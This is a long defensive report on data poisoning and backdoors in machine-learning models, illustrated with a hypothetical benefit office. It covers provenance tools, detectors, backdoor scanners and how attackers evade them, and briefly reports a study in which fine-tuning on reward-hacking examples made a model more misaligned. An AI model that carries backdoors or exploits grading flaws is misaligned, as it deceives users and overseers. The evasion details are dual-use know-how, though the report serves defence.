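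Dilution does sometimes work against backdoors. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier research in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data used to train a model failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all harmful requests. In their own experiments, the effect weakened again when the average training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. They used small models and poisoned data they designed themselves, so it isn't clear how often clean data would strengthen a real attack.

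A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these cases applies. The office may want more clean data for accuracy, but it should not count that data as a control against backdoors. One technique that ASD's ACSC suggests, creating slightly altered copies of existing records, could even add poisoned data. If the office made nine copies of every past claim without knowing that 250 were poisoned, it could have 2,500 poisoned claims, with the poisoned share unchanged.

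### Training, fine-tuning or buying a model

An organisation that trains its own classifier should ask how many records one person could add or change. None of these experiments used a classifier like the benefit office's, so the office can't know whether an attacker would need fifty altered claims or five thousand. It can still avoid setting its alarms as percentages, because a rule that allows 0.1% of records to be suspicious would let through 1,000 of its 1,000,000 past claims. An ordinary applicant adds one or two claims a year, but an employee who can edit the file might change hundreds in an afternoon. The office should therefore restrict and record staff edits before it worries much about individual applicants.

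Fine-tuning usually uses far less data, so a thorough check is more practical. If the office fine-tuned a model on 5,000 past letters, one person spending a minute on each could read them all in about 83 hours. But reading them might not reveal a problem that arises only when datasets are combined.

Clarke and colleagues demonstrated this with training sets of 970 examples. In the poisoned examples, an instruction asked a model to exploit flaws in how a task was graded, and the model did so. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the same instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but was only 4.5% under an ordinary one. An organisation that buys fine-tuning data should therefore check each dataset separately and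 also test the model trained on the final mixture, using the instructions found in each source.

A buyer can do neither. ASD's ACSC suggests that developers should ideally provide evidence that their filtering works, such as test results, as well as the assurances about known compromised data. Buyers should ask for this evidence, but a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned documents would still leave 250 out of 250,000. Fine-tuning a purchased model on clean data is not a dependable remedy either, given how well the agent backdoor survived it. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. For the office, that again means the payment ceiling and a caseworker's approval, which don't require anyone to know the trigger.

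### Is the risk overstated?

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and they found no sign that anyone was exploiting expired domains to do so. In the 2025 incident count described earlier, poisoning was one of several categories that together made up only nine of 133 incidents. Anthropic argues that getting any chosen text into a developer's training data is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, and that the attack then has to survive later training and the developer's defences. For a criminal who wants €500 from the benefit office, forging a letter would be much easier than poisoning a model.

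A successful backdoor may leave no sign. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one, and never ran the attacker's program in a standard test of ordinary requests. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of risks in health systems, also describes compromised models as indistinguishable from sound ones under standard testing. If each backdoor had a 5% chance of being found, there would be a 36% chance that twenty had all gone undetected (0.95 to the power of 20).

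The small number of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that few exist, though it does not suggest that there are many. Attackers also have to use a backdoor to gain anything from it, and some uses are conspicuous. A company would probably notice if its agents began running a stranger's program. The benefit office might not notice a backdoor in its classifier, because a false claim that passes without a flag looks like any other fraud the classifier missed. If 20 of the 17,000 claims each month were false claims of this kind, a random monthly review of 100 claims would include one about every eight or nine months, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it as false.

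## How can an organisation show that data and models have not been altered?

Tests of a finished model often fail to reveal a backdoor, so an organisation has a better chance of catching tampering if it checks the data before training. Cryptographic tools are reliable, need few resources, and can show that nobody has changed a record since a certain moment. With some extra work, they can also show who made each authorised change.

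### Hashes, signatures, logs and Merkle trees

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The benefit office can store the hash of its past claims today, compute it again next month and compare the two. If they match, the file is unchanged. But an intruder who can edit both the file and the stored hash can make them match again, so the office has to keep the hash where the intruder can't change it.

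A digital signature removes this weakness. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the file's hash and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that this person was the key's rightful owner or when they signed, since people can steal keys and set back clocks. Whoever checks the signature also needs the right public key. In the mailing-list post *Best practices for signature verification*, Josefsson (2026) argues that developers of newer signing tools have given up on solving that problem.

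An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The person running the log could still recompute every later entry to hide the change. To prevent this, the organisation can send the latest hash to its auditor every day, so that a rewritten log would not match the auditor's copy of the hash. Public logs rely on outsiders, called monitors or witnesses, in a similar way.

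A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one record without having all the others. Suppose a file has 1,048,576 records, which is 2 to the power of 20. (The office could reach this number by adding 48,576 blanks to its million claims.) Software builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes every record, which gives 1,048,576 hashes.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288.
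3. It repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. This takes 20 rounds in total.

The office signs the root and gives it to the auditor. To show later that a claim was in the file, the office supplies the claim, its position and 20 hashes, one for each round of pairing. The auditor hashes the claim, combines the result with the first of the 20, hashes again, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the signed root, the claim was in the file with exactly that content.

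The 20 hashes take up 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, compared with about 34 megabytes for a full list of the records' hashes. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. If the roots of two copies differ, software can also use the tree to find a single altered record in 20 steps by following the differing branch down from the root.

Hashes can leak information when a record has few possible values. An auditor could guess the details of a neighbouring claim, hash the guess and see whether the hashes match. The office should therefore add a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

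### The "AI Data Security" guidance

*AI Data Security* applies several of these tools to AI. ASD's ACSC, the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their partners published this guidance in May 2025. It combines ten general practices, including access control, encryption and secure deletion, with advice on three risks: data from outside suppliers, maliciously modified data, and drift.

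For data that an organisation holds itself, the agencies recommend signing the original version. Whoever changes a record should sign the new version, and the database should store it as a new entry with a description of the change. The result is a provenance database, a signed, append-only record of where data came from and what happened to it. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the run and audit the whole database.

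The agencies also recommend signature methods that are expected to withstand attacks by quantum computers. This matters for records kept for a long time, because an attacker who later broke an older method could forge signatures on them.

An organisation that uses data from elsewhere needs a hash from the source, such as those that now protect some image collections from split-view poisoning. Pages gathered from the open web have no approved original to compare with. For these, ASD's ACSC suggests looking for agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. It advises organisations that lack the resources for proper checks to avoid web-crawled data until better safeguards exist.

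Photos and other media can carry content credentials, which are cryptographically protected records of who made a file, what tool they used and what edits followed. They could show the benefit office that someone had edited a picture of a tenancy agreement. The agencies point out that credentials alone do not establish whether content is true, and a camera that signs its pictures will also sign a picture of a forged letter. Most honest applicants will upload files without credentials, so the office can't treat missing credentials as suspicious.

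### Checking the past claims before retraining

At the benefit office, the monthly routine could work like this:

1. When a caseworker decides a claim, the claims system signs the record with that caseworker's key and adds its hash to the log.
2. When someone corrects a claim, the system keeps the old version and logs the new one with the person's signature and a reason.
3. On retraining day, the training program recomputes every hash and looks for a matching log entry with an authorised signature. It also checks that no logged claim is missing.
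4. If anything fails, training stops. The office keeps last month's classifier in use, finds the altered claims, restores them from a backup and investigates.
5. If everything matches, the training server signs the new classifier together with the Merkle root of the claims, the version of the training code and the settings.

The last step creates a provenance record for the model. If the office discovers a year later that a group of claims was false, it can use the record to find which classifiers were trained on them.

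An ordinary computer can hash a million claims of 2 kilobytes each, or 2 gigabytes in total, in less than a minute. Managing keys for all the caseworkers and dealing with false alarms take far more effort. If a software update rewrote every date in a different format, every hash would change even though the facts were the same. Staff who see a harmless alarm every month will soon learn to override it, so the office should convert claims to one fixed format before hashing them and sign any planned conversion as a revision.

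The stop rule also lets a saboteur block retraining by altering one claim. The office can tolerate a classifier that is a month out of date, but it should decide in advance who may restart training.

The office needs to plan for deletion because EU data protection law may require it to erase old claims. ASD's ACSC recommends an append-only database where feasible, but accepts that organisations may need to delete older material. If the log contains only hashes, the office can erase a claim and its secret random number, add a signed entry recording the deletion, and leave the existing entries unchanged.

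The earlier calculation assumed that checks before retraining would miss one change in ten. Comparing hashes would catch almost every change that bypassed the log, so nearly all the remaining misses would be changes that someone signed with a valid key.

### Signed models and build records

A model file needs the same protection as the data, because an attacker can replace the finished model without touching the training data. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a specification for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). A model often consists of many files. The signing software writes a manifest that lists the path and hash of each one (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). The publisher signs the manifest, so a single signature covers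 the weights, the settings and every other listed file.

Publishers can sign with their own keys or use Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an existing account, such as a work email address. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person verifying a model has to state whose signature to expect. Otherwise, the check would accept a malicious model signed under the attacker's own name.

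Some large publishers and platforms have adopted model signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF has worked with Google to build signing into Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets. A signature gives protection only if someone checks it, and these examples don't show how many users do.

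A signature on an uploaded model also doesn't show how the publisher made it. OpenSSF notes that public model collections don't indicate whether an upload matches what its developers intended to train. Another OpenSSF project, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), addresses this for software in general. SLSA defines build provenance as a statement of which source files and steps produced a given result. Build Level 1 requires this statement. At Level 2, the hosted server that runs the build signs it, and at Level 3 the server also prevents the people who start builds from accessing the signing key.

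At Level 3, a data scientist who starts the benefit office's monthly retraining could not pass off a different classifier as its result. The statement would need to list the claims file and training settings as well as the code, since a model depends on all three.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When researchers discover a flaw in a component, an organisation can search its lists to see which of its systems use that component. A bill of materials for AI also lists models and datasets. If a public dataset was found to contain planted records, the benefit office could check whether any of its models were trained on it.

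Both common formats cover AI. CycloneDX added support for models in version 1.5 in June 2023, and its current version, 1.7, dates from October 2025. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added support for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 elements that a bill of materials for AI should contain. They include a hash of each model and dataset, the origin of the data, how its owners collected and labelled it, and the predecessor of any fine-tuned model. The group considered including how much autonomy a system has, which would help in judging the damage from a compromise, but decided not to make it a separate element. A bill of materials for the office's assistant could therefore meet this standard without stating that the assistant can release payments on its own.

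The G7 list is voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, say that practical use of such lists is at an early stage, and criticise several G7 elements as too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. They know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce these lists internally, and several companies sell tools for making them. But there is no broad agreement on the minimum a list must contain, so what a buyer receives may vary widely if they ask only for "an AI bill of materials".

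Governments have mostly issued recommendations. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with 17 partner agencies, adds hashes and signatures to the general list for software but creates no new requirements. For AI, it refers readers to the G7 document.

EU law goes further in some respects. According to Friedman and Leiserson, the AI Act requires technical documentation on matters such as training data and its provenance, though not as a bill of materials. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation. Most of that law applies from 11 December 2027, as Trent (2026) notes in *SBOMs Under Pressure*. Buyers may still have to ask for the bill of materials, because manufacturers do not necessarily give technical documentation to customers.

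A bill of materials contains only what its author chose to include. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out in its headline that the guidance provides no way to detect omissions. But CISA wants authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. The benefit office should require suppliers to make this distinction, because not knowing where data came from is a different problem from refusing to disclose it.

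Lists for cloud services also go out of date quickly. CISA warns that sending a new one after every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. The office's language model runs on the supplier's servers, so asking for a list with each new model version would be more practical than asking with every small software update.

### What can a buyer verify about a purchased model?

The benefit office has to rely on evidence from the supplier because it can't hash a model that stays on the supplier's servers. A hash would also not show what data went into the model.

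The cheapest evidence is an attestation, a signed statement about the model and its data. It should name the exact model version, because a statement about January's model may not apply to the one in use in March. It should also cover any earlier models from which the current one was developed. A supplier that fine-tuned another company's model may know a lot about the fine-tuning data but nothing about the original training data. ASD's ACSC advises organisations to track training data through such model lineages. The buyer still has to trust the supplier's honesty and competence, but a contract that makes the supplier liable for false statements gives it a reason to check before signing.

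Trusted hardware can replace some of that trust. Some processors have a secure enclave, an isolated area that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the result with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The office could use this signature to check that the supplier was running the agreed model. If the training also took place in an enclave, the signature could cover the training program and the hash of its data. Using an enclave requires suitable hardware and slows the computation somewhat. It also assumes that the manufacturer is honest and the chip is secure, although researchers have repeatedly found ways to break such protections.

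#### Proving which data trained a model

A more ambitious idea is for the developer to prove what data it used to train the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines this problem and calls a solution a "proof of training data". In this scheme, the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The verifier then has three main ways to test whether that data and code produced the checkpoints.

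One test relies on a model temporarily doing better on data it has just seen. If a developer claims to have used certain text just before the tenth checkpoint, that checkpoint should predict the text unusually well. A sample of 1% of the data was enough to spot made-up checkpoints and to flag text that the developer claimed to have used but had skipped.

Another test requires the developer to derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in the data would change both, which stops the developer from later finding a more respectable dataset that fits the same model. Without such a rule, a developer might produce two valid records for one model. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that the model would then appear both to have learned from a given example and not to have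 learned from it.

The verifier can also repeat part of the training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This is the only one of the three tests that directly exposes secret additions, because the verifier can't test whether a model remembers text it has never seen. It also takes the most computation. The other tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but repeating all of the training would take too much to be practical.

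In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues divided the training of a small language model into 18 segments. If a developer hid extra data in one segment and the verifier repeated two at random, the repeats would miss it eight times out of nine. A large addition would still cause a visible jump in the weights, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and therefore can't yet detect a planted backdoor. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, now part of the training of most assistants, because the model learns from its own attempts and nobody knows that data in advance.

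Another drawback is that the verifier sees the developer's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this by letting someone prove a mathematical statement without revealing the data behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first commits to a dataset and a model, and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. An auditor can later request calculations on the hidden data. Another system proves that a decision tree, a simple kind of classifier, met fairness rules during training. An outside body could use something similar to check the benefit office's classifier without seeing any claims.

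These proofs require too much computation for large models. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that one system takes just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each update of a 2-billion-parameter model would take about three minutes, and training involves many thousands of updates.

Liu and Sharma propose a faster method. During training, software records a fingerprint of the model and a hash of the data at every update, and links the records in a signed chain. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient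 for poisoning.

Random checks are more likely to catch a developer who secretly adds poisoned documents if the documents are spread over more updates. If k updates contain poisoned documents, the chance that the checks miss all k updates is 0.99 to the power of k. With 250 documents spread over 250 updates, the checks would catch at least one affected update about 92% of the time, compared with about 10% if the documents were packed into ten updates. Packing them might weaken the backdoor, however, since Souly and colleagues found that poisoning needed more examples when many of them shared a batch.

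The method assumes that the developer can't tamper with the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make tampering difficult, but describe this as an engineering assumption. They have tested the method only on models with up to 2 billion parameters. A verifier who has the model's weights can use it to check whether a given text was part of the training, but confirming the full declared dataset also requires the data. The method can't certify either for a model that customers can reach only over the internet, like the office's.

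| Evidence | Extra cost | What the buyer has to trust | Would it expose 250 planted documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's attestation | Staff time | The supplier's honesty and filters | Only if the supplier had found them |
| Trusted hardware | Special processors, some loss of speed | The chip's manufacturer and design | Not if they were in the approved data |
| Tests by Choi and colleagues | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | A verifier who sees all data, weights and code | Probably not |
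| Zero-knowledge proof | Too high for large models | The cryptography | Not if they were in the declared data |
| Method of Liu and Sharma | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A checking program on the developer's machines | Often if undeclared; not if in the declared data |

Proofs of training data mainly protect against a dishonest developer. If an outsider plants text on the web and the developer uses it without knowing what it contains, that text becomes part of the declared data. The developer can still use the proof to show whether the model was trained on a poisoned document once researchers have identified it.

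### Poisoned originals and insiders with keys

The same limitation applies to the office's own claims. If it starts signing records this month, it will also sign any that someone secretly altered in earlier years. Before signing anything, it should compare the file with old backups or paper originals. Software can easily compare the whole file with a backup, but the result is only as trustworthy as the backup. Checking against paper is slower, even with sampling. If 250 of the million claims were altered, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 22% chance of including at least one of them, and the office would need to sample about 12,000 for a 95% chance.

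Signatures also do not stop an insider with a valid key, who can relabel a fraudulent claim as honest and sign the change like any other correction. The office can make this harder by requiring a second employee to sign every change to a decided claim. It should also keep the keys in hardware that signs records but never releases the keys, so that nobody can copy them. The employee who manages the keys should not have permission to edit claims.

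The log helps even when these measures fail. If a caseworker who normally signs five corrections a month signs 300 in an afternoon, a simple count will show it before the next retraining. An insider who makes three changes a month would not stand out. But if the office later catches that person, it can list every claim they signed, remove or recheck those claims, and retrain the classifier.

Stolen keys are harder to deal with, because the office has to separate the owner's signatures from the thief's. A thief can backdate a signature, so the office can use the hashes that the auditor received each day, rather than the dates inside the signatures, to tell which entries were in the log before the theft. Those entries must be genuine, and the office can ask the key's owner to confirm the later ones.

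## How can bad records be found before a model learns from them?

Hashes and signatures protect a record against later changes, but they don't reveal claims that were already false when the office signed it. To find such claims, an organisation has to examine the records' contents. Broken records are fairly easy to find, but finding wrong labels and deliberately planted claims takes more work and gives less certain results.

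### Ordinary data validation

Data validation compares records with written rules about what they should look like. The rules form a schema, which lists each field, its type and its permitted values. At the benefit office, the checks might look like this:

| Check | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Schema | A claim with no income field, or with text where a number belongs |
| Range | A monthly rent of €90,000 |
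| Duplicates | A claim entered twice, which gives it double weight in training |
| Missing metadata | A decision with no date or caseworker, which nobody can trace |
| Overlap between training and test data | Renewals by one household in both sets, which make the classifier look more accurate than it is |

Much of current practice goes back to a system at Google. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue that errors in input data can cancel out any gains from better algorithms, so companies should look after their data as carefully as their code. According to Colyer, in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Google used the system to check petabytes of data a day and released its core library as open source. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists missing fields, out-of-range values and wrong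 types among the problems the library finds.

False alarms are a persistent problem in data validation. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a newer method at a large technology company, where its precision was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

Simple rules also miss errors that look plausible. If a form sends a monthly income of €1,500 to a field for annual income, the value passes a range check, since a few applicants earn that little in a year. A rule that compares income with rent is more likely to catch the error. An attacker who fills in the form normally will pass all these checks.

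### Finding wrong labels

A well-formed claim can still have the wrong label, such as "honest" on a claim that a reviewer found to be fraudulent. Confident learning uses a classifier's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. *Confident Learning* (2019) estimates how often each true label occurs among the records with each given label. With two labels, the method works roughly as follows:

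1. Divide the claims into five groups. Train a classifier on four of them and use it to score the fifth, then repeat until every claim has a score from a classifier that didn't learn from it.
2. For each label, take the claims that have it and average the probability that the classifier gives to that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. List every claim for which the probability of the other label reaches that label's threshold.

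A separate threshold for each label matters when one label is rare. Suppose the classifier gives known frauds an average fraud probability of only 40%. A claim labelled "honest" with a fraud probability of 45% would then go on the list, although a simple cut-off at 50% would have missed it.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to find suspected label errors in ten widely used test sets. People then checked the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. At that rate, the office's file would contain 33,000 wrong labels even if no one had attacked it.

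People should check the list of flagged records before anyone changes a label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that, on one well-known image collection, the errors that confident learning flagged did not match well with those that people recognised. The method also misses consistent mistakes, such as the undeclared partners that reviewers rarely notice, because the classifier's predictions agree with the false labels. It can miss a backdoor for the same reason, since a classifier that has learned the trigger confidently predicts the attacker's label.

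### How poison detectors work

Most detectors look for records that stand out from the rest. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that these detectors assume poisoned records lie far from clean ones, either in the data itself or in the model's internal representation of it. An attacker who knows this can design records that don't stand out.

The simplest detectors are outlier tests, which remove records that are far from their neighbours or that the model fits unusually poorly. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to get past several such tests, partly by placing poisoned records close together so that each had near neighbours. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

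Spectral signatures, a method from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search inside the model. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data and records the numbers that each example produces in one of its later layers. Among the examples with a given label, each one receives the score

s = ((r − m) · v)²,

where r is the example's list of numbers, m is the average list for that label, and v is the direction in which the lists vary most. A model that has learned a backdoor reacts strongly to the trigger, so poisoned examples tend to lie far out along v. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

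Tran and colleagues used a collection with 5,000 images per label. As few as 250 poisoned images made a model misclassify more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger. After filtering, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a model trained on clean data.

Activation clustering uses the same internal numbers but divides the examples with each label into groups. The defender discards any group that looks suspicious. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) tested both methods and two later ones, SCAn and SPECTRE, against attackers who tried to evade detection.

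These attackers added the trigger to some images but left their labels correct, so the model could not rely on the trigger alone. They also put several faint versions of the trigger in the training data and used the strong version only in the attack. The model's internal representations of the poisoned and clean images were then similar, but the attack still worked.

| Detector | Poison caught, simple trigger | Poison caught, hidden trigger | Images discarded from a wholly clean dataset |
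|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98% | 10% | 15% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0% | 1.5% |

The hidden attack became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approached 1,000, but it worked with fewer. The results in the table are for 150 poisoned images in a training set of about 50,000.

Even successful filtering discards clean data. The spectral signatures method removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned examples from every label, because the defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose. When it caught 98% of the simple poison, it also discarded 4.2% of the clean images, or about 14 for every poisoned image.

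Influence estimation traces a prediction back to the training records that contributed most to it. An attacker who can add only a few records needs each one to have a large effect. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) therefore look for predictions that depend on an unusual number of very influential records. Earlier estimators tended to overlook records that the model already fitted well, and poisoned records are often among these. After correcting for this, their method found up to 100% of the poisoned records with no false alarms. It also worked against an attacker who had optimised the poison to evade it.

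Influence estimation was more robust than the other methods, but the defender has to examine a prediction that the attacker wanted to change. It would be most useful to the office after a reviewer found a false claim that the classifier had passed. The office could then trace the past claims that influenced that decision and remove any planted ones before the next retraining.

### Poison in language-model training data

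Recent detectors for language models do well against conspicuous triggers. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how each record would change a model's final layer during fine-tuning. Poisoned records tend to change the layer in more directions at once, because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor from them. In one test, 10% of a set of questions and answers contained trigger words. The false-alarm rates below are derived from the paper's reported scores.

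| Filter | Poisoned records caught | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CUBE | 100% | About 20% |
| GradSentry | 100% | About 9% |
| GraCeFul | 89% | Almost none |

None of the models trained after this filtering responded to the trigger, even though GraCeFul's output still contained some poisoned records. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) found that CUBE mistakenly removed so many clean records that the resulting model performed worse.

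Poison without odd words or harmful content is much harder to filter. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), most configurations of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found no poisoned examples, and the best missed most of them. Developers' filters for web text don't solve the problem either, since Graf and colleagues concluded that planted comments do not lower the rating these filters give a page.

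Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested an even subtler attack in *Phantom Transfer*. They told a language model to admire a person, country or religion and give very short answers to ordinary questions. They then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the admired subject. The remaining answers included a temperature conversion and a definition of a technical term. Other models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the subject.

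No filter flagged more than 6% of the poisoned records, about the same rate as for clean records. One filter was a language model that was given the attack's method and target. GPT-4.1 trained on the data this filter had cleaned still named Ronald Reagan in 64% of its answers when asked for a favourite, compared with 80% when records were deleted at random instead. The same kinds of filter had caught every poisoned record in an older attack that inserted a strange word.

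In the main experiments, all the fine-tuning records were poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean ones, the effect depended on the share of records that were poisoned rather than the number, unlike the gibberish backdoor that needed only 250 documents. The attack therefore mostly threatens organisations that get a large part of their fine-tuning data from one supplier or one model. The records looked harmless to Draganov and colleagues, but they did not formally test whether human readers would notice a pattern.

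### Scanning a finished model

An organisation that downloads a model without its training data can only look for signs of poison in the model itself. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe, relies on the tendency of models to memorise the examples that gave them a backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. A backdoored model often repeats pieces of its poisoned training data.
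2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model's internal attention and its answers change.
4. If one of the ten most suspicious fragments changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

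The scanner works best if the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, so a search for recurring fragments would have had almost nothing to find.

False-alarm rates can also change when developers train their models differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. The scanner wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both of which were trained in smaller steps than the models used to set its threshold. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

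Attackers who try to evade a scanner may weaken their own backdoor. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), an attacker who knew roughly how an audit worked poisoned 12 models. The audit still detected 7 of them, and the attack became less effective in all 12. But the attacker did not know the final detection rule, and most of the attacks had become too weak to be a serious test of the audit.

The benefit office can't run these scanners on its assistant because the supplier keeps the model's files. It could ask the supplier to run one and report the result, along with how many clean models the scanner has wrongly flagged.

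### Why a good detector discards mostly honest records

Most published tests use far more poison than an organisation is likely to have. Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned claims and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Its results on the office's million past claims depend heavily on how many of them are poisoned:

| Poisoned claims | Poisoned claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Poisoned share of all flagged claims |
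|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 250 | 238 | 9,998 | 2.3% |

In general, if π is the poisoned share, t the share of poison that the detector catches and f the share of honest records it wrongly flags, then the poisoned share of the flagged records is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

With 250 poisoned claims, the office would discard about 42 honest claims for each poisoned one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.024% for even half of the flagged claims to be poisoned. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which presents a detector for retrieval stores, acknowledges that when attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber true ones unless the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

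Even if a detector removes only 10,000 claims out of a million, the losses fall mainly on unusual people, because detectors look for unusual records. *TraceGuard* (2026) illustrates how uneven such losses can be, using a detector designed for captioned images. The detector removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean collections when it checked each collection separately. When the researchers mixed three clean sources in equal parts, it removed 20% overall, including 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another. Some clean examples looked suspicious by several measures at once, so requiring the measures to agree would not fully solve the problem.

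Suppose 2,000 of the office's past claims were genuine claims from people who rent a mooring for a houseboat. If the detector flagged 41% of them, the office would delete 820 genuine claims, and the detector's overall false-alarm rate could still be 1%. The next classifier would have fewer examples of honest houseboat claims and might flag more of the new ones for fraud review, which would delay payments to people who live on boats.

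The office should therefore use the detector to choose claims for a person to check, so that genuine claims flagged by mistake stay in the file. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the 17,000 new claims each month would produce about 170 false alarms, which would take eight or nine hours to check at three minutes each. The office should also count how many flagged claims come from each type of household, since the overall rate can hide a case like the houseboats.

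A varied set of verified records can reduce false alarms. *SAGE* (2026) detects poisoned records by comparing each record with examples that people have already checked. The method wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when the checked examples covered all the image categories evenly, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen without regard to category. If the office builds a verified set, it should deliberately include the less common kinds of claim.

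### A defence with a proof

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, take a different approach that doesn't require anyone to identify the poisoned records. It limits how much each record can affect a decision. The benefit office could apply it in three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each past claim and use it to assign the claim to one of 250 parts. Each part gets about 4,000 claims.
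2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Have all 250 classifiers vote on each new claim, and follow the majority.

Suppose 160 classifiers vote to flag a claim and 90 vote to pass it. Because the hash depends only on each past claim's content, adding or deleting one past claim affects only one part and therefore one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from "flag" to "pass", which reduces the 70-vote lead by two.

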